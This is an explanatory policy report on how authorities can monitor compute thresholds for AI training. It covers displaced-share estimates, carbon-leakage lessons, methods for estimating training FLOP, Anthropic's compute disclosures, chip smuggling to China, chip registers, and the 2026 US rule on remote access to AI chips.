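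The average gap across all products was negative because China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports, the opposite of what evasion would produce. The likely reason is that Chinese customs counted some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong, such as Taiwanese exports, as coming from Hong Kong. The size of the gap therefore could not be used to measure evasion. The slope of the gap against the tax rate was still informative, because a product faced the same tax whether it came from Hong Kong or only passed through it. Confusing the two saved no tax, so these errors should not vary with the tax rate.

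In 1996 the highest and lowest tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed products. After China introduced uniform furniture rates in 1997, that 64% difference shrank to about 3%.

Fisman and Wei could also tell how importers evaded taxes. The gap for a product was larger when similar products were taxed at lower rates, which suggests that importers were relabelling goods as those products. After accounting for relabelling, Fisman and Wei found no evidence that importers under-reported the total quantity of goods. Much of the trade missing from one category had been recorded under a similar one. The same pattern could appear in compute records if a developer recorded part of a training run as evaluation or failed experiments, which the EU doesn't count.

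For AI, the two records might be a cloud company's bills and the training compute that its customer declares. The figures will never match exactly, because the two companies legitimately measure different things. A monitor should therefore look at how the gap changes with the size of the training run, not at the average gap. If the gap is about the same for runs of every size, poor bookkeeping is a likely explanation. If it grows sharply for runs whose bills suggest they exceeded the threshold, the monitor should ask why. The comparison is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because there is no outside bill and two records from the same company are hardly independent. Legitimate differences can also grow with size, for example if larger projects run more failed experiments.

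Mirror records can also miss a change of route. *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2005) found that traders sent a larger share of goods to China through Hong Kong rather than directly when Chinese tariffs were higher, although the detour brought no legal tax advantage. An authority that compares records on only one route could see the gap there close because traffic has moved to another.

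### The displaced share

With a baseline in place, the authority can work out how much of the lost regulated activity reappeared elsewhere:

displaced share = rise in substitute activity ÷ fall in regulated activity

Both changes are measured against the baseline, not against last year's figures. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Training runs in one year | Expected without the rule | Observed | Difference |
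|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 14 | 6 | −8 |
| Just below the threshold | 5 | 11 | +6 |

There are eight fewer runs above the threshold than the baseline predicts and six more below it, so the displaced share is 6/8, or 75%. The other two runs may have been cancelled, delayed, concealed or done abroad, or the baseline may be slightly wrong.

The displaced share is lower when measured by compute, because the new runs are much smaller than the ones they replaced. If the missing runs average 2 × 10^26 FLOP, they total 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If the extra runs average 8 × 10^25 FLOP, they total 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the displaced share is 30%.

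The number of runs is the better unit for questions about paperwork and oversight. Each covered model comes with a safety framework or a notification, so 75% is the share of lost reports that correspond to models that still exist in another form. Compute is better for questions about resources, such as whether developers are using fewer chips or less electricity. Neither unit is a good measure of danger, so the authority has to test the models for that. If five of the six extra runs match the missing ones in dangerous capabilities, the share by capability is 5/8, or about 63%.

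Counts are also not meaningful when the substitute takes a different form. If eight training runs disappear and 400 small fine-tuning projects appear, the displaced share would be 5,000%. An authority that wants one figure for several substitutes has to convert them to a common unit first, and compute or tested capability usually works better than a count.

The result is very sensitive to the baseline. The next table keeps the observed figures and the six extra runs, and changes only the number of runs the authority expected above the threshold.

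| Expected runs above the threshold | Fall | Displaced share by runs | Displaced share by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 150% | 60% |
| 12 | 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 14 | 8 | 75% | 30% |
| 18 | 12 | 50% | 20% |

A share above 100% is possible, since a developer could replace one large run with two smaller ones. More often it probably means that some of the extra runs were unrelated to the rule, or that the baseline is too low. The number of runs also varies by chance. If runs occurred independently and the expected number was 14, six or fewer would occur in about 1.4% of years. If the expected number was 10, this would happen in about 13% of years. An authority should publish a range of shares and show which assumptions produce each end.

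The formula also doesn't show that the runs below the threshold moved there from above it. Six small companies might have entered the market in the same year that large ones cut back. With so few runs, officials can check whether the same developers account for both the drop above the threshold and the rise below it.

### What climate policy learned about forecasts

Climate economists have worked on this problem for decades. An emissions trading system caps the emissions of certain companies and makes them hold tradable permits. If this raises costs, some production may move to places without a cap. Economists call the result carbon leakage and usually express it as the rise in emissions outside the system divided by the cut inside it, which is the displaced share measured in emissions.

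*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies, after excluding others for faults such as badly chosen control groups. Across 25 modelling studies, which forecast leakage, the average rate was about 27%, and individual estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means emissions outside the system also fell, for instance because cleaner technology spread.

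By contrast, three studies of what happened to international trade afterwards gave a pooled effect of 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.09), which is not statistically significant. This figure measures a change in trade rather than a leakage rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 27% leakage that models predicted. Models do usually seem to give higher leakage rates than later studies find, as Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* also notes.

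This is partly because the policy was milder in practice. Most of the later studies cover the first three phases of the EU system, when vulnerable industries received generous free permits. A recession and changes in demand also affected trade, and their effects are hard to separate from those of carbon prices. Many of the models also assume that capital cannot move, so they leave out companies that build their next factory elsewhere. Trade data alone would suggest that little had moved, but when researchers looked at investment directly, they found a clear effect, with a pooled estimate of 1.07 and an interval from 0.54 to 1.59.

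Forecasts and later evidence agreed better on electricity in the United States, where power plants outside a regional scheme can sell across state lines. The estimated increase in coal generation outside the regulated areas was small but statistically significant, at 0.05, and the estimate for other generation was higher but very uncertain. This suggests that displacement appears sooner and more clearly when buyers can switch without building anything. Switching to a rival's model over the internet is probably like buying electricity, while moving a large training run to a new data centre abroad is probably more like investment. If so, an authority could detect users switching models within months but still need years to judge whether training has moved.

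Two findings in the review are more directly relevant to compute thresholds. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that size thresholds in emissions trading push resources towards smaller, more polluting firms that the system doesn't cover. They also report that Japanese companies under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well as their regulated ones. Similarly, a developer that writes a safety framework for its largest model may apply it to smaller ones. A rule can therefore displace some activity and also bring benefits outside its scope, so a monitor that treats a company's uncovered models as an unaffected comparison group would underestimate what the rule achieved.

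An average can also hide where the movement happens. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, puts the median leakage rate in manufacturing at around 3% but the mean at 14%, because rates are much higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. For AI, it would make sense to report the movement to each substitute separately before combining the figures.

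### Few developers, early reactions and cheaper training

A climate study can draw on thousands of factories, but only a few companies train the largest models, so one company's schedule can change the result. In the invented example above, if one developer had postponed two of the eight missing runs from December to February, the true fall would be six and the displaced share would rise from 75% to 100%. Statistical tests that treat the runs as independent will overstate the certainty of any result. With fewer than twenty runs, reviewing each one with its developer will often be more useful than a regression.

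Developers may also react before a rule starts. Importers who knew the Chinese tariff reform of October 1997 was coming could have delayed their shipments, and Fisman and Wei had no way to correct for this. In AI, a company might release a model early to beat a deadline. If two releases move from the year after the rule to the year before, the earlier year gains two and the later year loses two, so releases appear to fall by four. Ending the baseline when the rule became likely, rather than when it took effect, reduces the problem. A sudden measure such as Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT gives companies and users much less time to prepare, so early reactions distort the before-and-after comparison less.

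The baseline for California's threshold has to be a forecast, because no record exists of how many models above 10^26 FLOP developers built before anybody had proposed a rule at that level. A US executive order had already used 10^26 FLOP as a reporting line in 2023, and the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed it, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025. Epoch AI has made one such forecast, of around 30 models above the line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These forecasts rely on outside estimates of compute, and according to IT之家, Anthropic says that outsiders have generally overestimated how much it uses. If a forecast counts several Claude models as above 10^26 FLOP when they were below it, the authority will find a shortfall that no rule caused.

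The effect of more efficient training is the hardest to separate from avoidance. When a better method shrinks a run from just above the threshold to just below it, the upper count falls by one and the lower count rises by one. The formula gives a displaced share of 100%, exactly as it would if the developer had trimmed the run to avoid the law. Suppose that five of the 14 expected runs would have shrunk in this way without any rule. The baseline becomes 9 above the threshold and 10 just below it. The observed counts are 6 and 11, a fall of three and a rise of one, so the displaced share is 33% and only one run is left to explain.

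An authority won't know whether the right number is five, though, because developers often use efficiency gains to train a more capable model with the same compute. It can report two baselines, one assuming that developers reduce their compute and one assuming that they keep it the same. It can also look at runs far from any threshold. If those shrank at a similar rate, ordinary progress is the more likely explanation for the runs that fell below a threshold.

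Whatever method it uses, an authority should publish its baseline and its calculation before the rule takes effect, since afterwards it will be tempted to choose the version that makes the rule look good. Companies can help by publishing figures early. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released their pre-training loss over time, and Kaplan was responding to a proposal that developers commit to common limits based partly on that measure. If the two companies adopt such limits, those curves would show what each was doing beforehand. They measure loss on different data, so each curve would be a baseline only for the company that published it.

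## Estimating the computing power behind known models

Baselines and displaced shares both depend on how much compute each model took to train, which outsiders usually have to estimate. They can use the number of chips and the training time, or multiply the size of the model by the amount of text it learned from. If the developer publishes neither set of figures, outsiders have to use costs, prices or test scores instead.

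### Chips and time

The first method multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run reaches. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and runs stop when hardware fails.

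Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and averages 35% of that speed during the run. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run uses 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 5.2 million, or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

An outsider seldom knows the utilisation or the duration exactly, so a single figure is misleading. This table uses a plausible range for both.

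| Case | Utilisation | Days | Total with 20,000 chips | Total with 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 45 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Central | 35% | 60 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| High | 50% | 90 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

With 20,000 chips, even the low estimate is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so better information would not change whether the model counts as above it. With 40,000 chips, the central estimate is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the high estimate is above it.

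The low and high cases assume that both guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the two errors are independent, they will often partly cancel. Combining them on a logarithmic scale narrows the range for 40,000 chips to between 4.7 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, which still includes values on both sides of California's threshold.

Sometimes an outsider does not need to estimate utilisation. The earlier ceiling for Thomson Reuters' training run assumed that its chips ran at full speed throughout, so if that ceiling is below a threshold, the run is too.

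| Input | Where outsiders look | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Technical reports, executives' statements, cloud companies' announcements | The run may use only part of a cluster |
| Peak speed | The chip maker's specifications | The chip type may be a guess from the company and the year |
| Number format | Technical reports, or common practice at the time | The same chip has a different peak speed in each format |
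| Utilisation | Technical reports, or comparison with similar runs | Developers seldom publish it |
| Training time | Technical reports, start and finish dates in interviews | Pauses and restarts |

Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives examples of guesses about a model's hardware and number format. A Google model probably ran on the company's own chips, called TPUs, from the generation available that year. Models from before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers.

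A count of computing operations depends on the number format, which is easy to overlook. Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and older chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit operations. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to the forum user Vladimir Nesov in a reply to backslashN. The count for the same chips running for the same time could therefore be below a threshold in one format and well above it in another. An authority that asks for a compute figure should also ask for the format.

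### Parameters and training data

The second method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic that training requires:

compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it reads. Predicting each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active parameters.

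Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens at six FLOP per parameter per token. The amount of data is harder to check because outsiders can't determine it from the finished model. Anyone who counts only distinct text will also underestimate the compute of a model trained on the same text several times.

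When there is enough information to use both methods, each can check the other. In the example with 20,000 chips, running at full speed for 60 days would give about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. If the token count gave 2.5 × 10^25, the chips must have run at about 24% of peak, which is plausible. If it gave 9 × 10^25, they must have run at 87%, and the outsider should look for a mistake in the chip count, the dates or the data.

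### Costs, prices and test scores

Anthropic and OpenAI publish neither set of inputs for their leading models. The cost of a training run is sometimes public, and dividing it by the hourly price of renting a chip gives the number of chip-hours. If a run cost $30 million and chips cost $2 an hour (both figures invented), the developer bought 15 million chip-hours. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 35% utilisation, that is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

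Cost figures are often vague, though. According to a writer quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI used the company's comments on cost to estimate that the model took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which covers almost the whole range between the EU's threshold and California's.

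Test scores are the last resort for estimating a model's compute. Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to scores on each test, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to estimate the compute of models whose developers haven't disclosed it. To check the method, its researchers withheld known compute figures and estimated them from scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

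Five of the seven estimates checked were too high. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold. The method would also have wrongly put a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP above the threshold. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because part of their score comes from extra compute used when answering.

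### Epoch AI's lists of models

Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP is the most useful public starting point. Its researchers reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware, top scorers on benchmarks, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. The latest entries date from around the middle of 2025. The researchers left out modified versions of models already on the list, so the list will not include the fine-tuned substitutes that an authority wants to find.

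The list labels nine entries high-precision, mostly because the developer published the model's size and training data. It labels fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no numerical estimate, only reasons to think the model exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI found another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be.

Epoch AI's much larger database labels its entries Confident, Likely or Speculative. According to *Data on AI Models*, these labels mean the estimate may be off by a factor of up to 3, 10 or 30, and the *Changelog* specifies that these ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Even a "Confident" estimate of 5 × 10^25 could therefore represent a true value between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. Anyone who sorts the downloaded data by compute should keep the label next to each number.

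Nine of the 25 listed models with compute figures are within a factor of two of the EU threshold. One of these, Inflection-2.5, is on the list partly by assumption. Its developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used 1.0 × 10^25, Epoch AI assumed it had used at least as much. That is a reasonable guess for a survey, but a better training method would also explain the result.

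Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, is high-precision and well above that level, so it is fairly safe to say the model exceeded it. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and Epoch AI's reasoning gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's more recent summary lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

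### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates against a developer's own account. Those estimates had typically been too high, even though many leave out post-training, which Anthropic's figure includes. Kaplan attributed the low figures mainly to better algorithms.

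Nesov's reply shows how this can happen. He had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He inferred the model's size partly from what it costs to run, assuming a profit margin and a level of utilisation, and arrived at 650 billion active parameters. He then assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion in total. The formula gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or 3.0 × 10^26.

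After the disclosure he lowered the utilisation he had assumed for running the model, so a smaller model now fits the same prices. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of his original estimate. He also now thinks that Anthropic trained in a 16-bit format rather than 8-bit, as he had assumed. Because an H100 runs 16-bit operations at about half the speed, his hardware estimate fell only by half, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The new figure is still a guess, which he adjusted to fit one statement from the company.

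Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that Opus 5.5 perhaps did too. If he is right, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under SB 53, even though most of its models this year were below that threshold.

The disclosure also doesn't justify dividing every outside estimate by four. If Anthropic does train more efficiently than its competitors, the same correction might be badly wrong for xAI or Google. A monitor could record its own estimates and compare them with any figures developers later publish. After several comparisons for one company, it would know roughly how much to adjust its estimates for that company.

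### Consequences for a trigger at 10^26

California cannot use outside estimates to reliably list the models its law covers. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so any estimate between about 4.5 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26 is too close to the threshold to show whether the law covers a model. Five of the 25 figures on Epoch AI's list are in that range, including those for GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, and only Grok-3 is above it. An estimate in the range is a good reason to ask the developer for its figure and the inputs behind it, but it is not evidence that the developer broke the law.

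Overestimates also distort the forecasts an authority might use as a baseline. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, an estimate four times too high is off by about ten months of growth.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. About 14 to 16 models would exceed it in a typical year, so the number of covered models would stay manageable as compute grows. But the authority would have to know the size of the largest run. Based on Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Based on David Sacks' figure of roughly 10^27 for leading models, it would be 10^26, and some models would be exempt only because someone had overestimated the compute behind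 a competitor's model.

Nesov also estimates how far better algorithms can lower a model's compute towards a fixed threshold. He guesses that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods get about three times as much from the same compute. An equally capable model would then need about 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. backslashN thinks the low figures are bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to build dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has established.

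### What a count of single runs leaves out

When legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to the 2025 article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers, so an estimate of pre-training compute covered nearly all of the total. The article found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At these rates, reasoning training that started at 10% of the pre-training total would overtake pre-training within a year. Its growth has to slow once it uses a large part of a company's chips, but it is no longer safe to assume the old ratio between the two stages.

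Epoch AI includes post-training in its totals where it can, but the formula based on parameters and tokens needs adjusting. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes another 6. If a model with 200 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on all of them, this stage takes 8 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That alone would exceed the EU's threshold, but an outside estimate based only on pre-training data would miss it.

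Epoch AI leaves the computing power used to generate synthetic data out of its totals, while the EU counts much of it. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data took about 25% as much computing power as pre-training, an unusually high share. An extra 25% would move a model from 8.5 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^25, over the EU threshold. It is also getting harder to define what to count, because the developers of Kimi K2 used models to produce whole practice environments, with tasks and marking schemes as well as text.

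**Experiments.** A final training run follows many trial runs, most of which never lead to a released model. Trial runs don't belong in an estimate for a single model, but they help produce better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for the next model. A company could move a lot of compute from large runs to experiments, and a list of models would show only smaller runs.

**Inference.** Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A model with 200 billion active parameters that processes a trillion tokens a day would use 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 in 25 days. Outsiders can estimate this total only from usage figures, which companies publish irregularly.

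### What a company can disclose about the rest

The company itself can measure all of this directly. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes how the company allocates compute. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. In research and development done with the help of AI agents, the share was 12%. Anthropic adds that safety research may need less compute than training frontier models, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean the company neglects it.

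These figures are useful for judging priorities but less useful for finding substitutes, because they don't divide the other 94% between pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments. Figures from a single week can also mislead. Suppose safety takes 6 out of 100 units of compute and a pre-training run takes 30. If that run ends and nothing replaces it, the safety share rises to 8.6% although nobody has done more safety work. A quarterly breakdown that included the missing categories would show a move from pre-training to reinforcement learning even if every model stayed below the threshold.

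Calculating shares of a developer's computing power also requires an estimate of its total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of all the computing power that each leading developer uses for research, development and inference, including chips it rents from other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The world's total was equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026.

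A developer with the equivalent of one million H100s, running at 35% of peak, could do about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A training run at California's threshold would use less than 1% of that.

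## Finding chips, clusters and cloud use that nobody declared

Outside estimates of training compute start from an announced model, so they miss developers that train in secret. Companies using smuggled chips also have strong reason to hide them. But chips come from a factory and need a building, electricity, money and staff, so power companies, customs offices, banks and cloud companies hold records that a monitor can use. Each source becomes useful at a different scale of activity.

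| Source | What it can reveal | Useful from | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and grid data | Large data centres and their power use | Tens of megawatts | Low, mostly analysts' time | Cannot distinguish training from other computing |
| Sales and customs records | Chips that never reached their stated destination | A single large shipment | Low, because the records exist | False labels, goods in transit |
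| Chip register with location checks | The owner and rough location of each chip | One chip | Moderate, mostly for chip makers and owners | Misses most chips already sold |
| Customer checks at cloud companies | Who rents chips, and who owns the renter | Wherever the law sets the line | Staff time at cloud companies | Front companies, work divided among providers |
| Financial records | Spending that does not fit the buyer's business | Millions of dollars | Low for the monitor, higher for banks | Informal payments |
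| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Any operation with staff | Low | Little reach inside hostile states |
| Inspections | What is actually in the building | One site | High per visit | Dummy equipment, dishonest inspectors |

### Buildings and electricity

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers the largest data centres impossible to hide because they use so much land and power. Epoch AI tracks these sites publicly, and grid operators hear about them early because a large site needs a new connection. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say the largest training runs draw well above 100 megawatts. About 80,000 households together use 100 megawatts.

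Smaller sites are harder to pick out in satellite images. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. At 35% of peak speed, they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. A 10-megawatt site, an ordinary size for a commercial data centre, would need well over a year to reach that threshold but only about seven weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Satellite images are therefore good evidence about training at California's scale but weak evidence about training at the EU's. The site needed to reach either threshold also gets smaller as new chips do more work per watt.

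Satellite images and power data cannot show whether a site is training models or answering users' requests, and a cryptocurrency mine has much the same steady demand for power. Some sites generate their own electricity, so the grid operator sees only part of what they use. The images and power data are cheap because satellite and power companies collect them anyway. Most of the cost comes from ruling out hundreds of ordinary data centres.

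### Sales and customs records

Fisman and Wei compared the trade records of Hong Kong and China, and the same method works for AI servers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The gap runs in the opposite direction from the one tariff evasion leaves, because here the exporter, not the importer, has something to hide. Chinese law does not stop local vendors from selling the chips, as GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* points out, so a Chinese buyer has little reason to misdescribe a delivery. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, since Chinese customs may have credited Malaysia with servers that were made there but travelled through another country,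 much as it credited Hong Kong with goods in transit. To test this, a monitor could check whether the gap is as wide for Malaysian goods that the US does not control.

Comparing purchases with the buyer's premises can be even more revealing. US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Supermicro of selling about $2.5 billion of AI servers through a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space that so many servers would need, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a red flag. That is a fair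 answer about an order for future delivery, but it doesn't explain where servers that have already shipped are housed.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's own check of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Some of the other 50,000 may have been in storage or in transit, so the gap justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling.

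A monitor can also start from the final buyer. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with company data and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips. One was direct purchase by Chinese universities and research institutes. GZERO Media reports that public records of such purchases continued into late 2026. A monitor can use these records without trusting anyone in the supply chain, but they cover only public institutions.

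Undeclared chips, clusters and cloud use are easier to find when authorities know what normal trade looks like. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chips. An authority that counted only Nvidia's sales would miss chips such as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

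### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. A single developer running all 660,000 at 35% of peak speed could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, some seventy times California's threshold.

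Epoch AI based the figure on two estimates. The first started from alleged diversions reported in indictments and news investigations, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for accusations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, reaching a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors inside China by the chips each sells in a year and added an allowance for buyers who import directly, which gave about 700,000. The two ranges overlap heavily, and Epoch AI averaged them, giving more weight to the first.

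Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend most on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, based on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The low end of its range is 10%, and the high end is 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be a million at a 10% detection rate but only 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't tell from the evidence which rate is closer.

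Two earlier estimates were lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also argued that the government knows little about the scale of smuggling partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces chip export controls, has too few resources. BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its workload grew.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents (90% range) | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 together |
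|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | |
| ChinaTalk | | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement adds less support than it would if they were. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the market half of its estimate. An error in CNAS's guess about sales per vendor would affect all three.

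In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* divides this by each chip's power rating to get as many as 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or about 2.1 million H200s. SemiAnalysis published no chip count, and the number is smaller if its figure includes cooling and other equipment. Its estimate may also cover much of 2026, which Epoch AI's does not.

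Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed chips were being smuggled, after long maintaining that there was no evidence of it, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

### Chip registers and location checks

A register would record who owns each advanced chip from the factory onwards, including when it is sold or scrapped. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. Smuggled chips may have no formal records. Most of the world's AI compute is still in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett warns that the minority that is unaccounted for could be enough for a large training run.

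A register records where the owner claims a chip is, and a location check tests the claim. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could use this to show that a chip was not in mainland China. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the network may be busy.

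Current chips do not have this feature, and chip makers can add it later only to chips that already have the right firmware, so the existing stock will stay outside the system for years. If a large group of chips stopped replying, the authority would have a reason to look for them, although chips also stop replying when owners switch them off or replace them. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip over the internet.

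### Renting controlled chips in another country

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, for example, rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

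Until November 2026, US law generally allowed companies to provide computing power over a network without treating it as an export. BIS had advised in 2009 that it was not one, and repeated this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 greatly narrows that exception. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

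Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of BIS's measure of chip performance, equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 35% of peak, that many chips could do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so the rule would cover a customer before it could train a model above the EU's threshold within a year.

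The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share work as a single system, and it applies when an existing site changes its use, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content. A data centre that already serves such customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS will take public comments until 19 January. The agency could still change the threshold.

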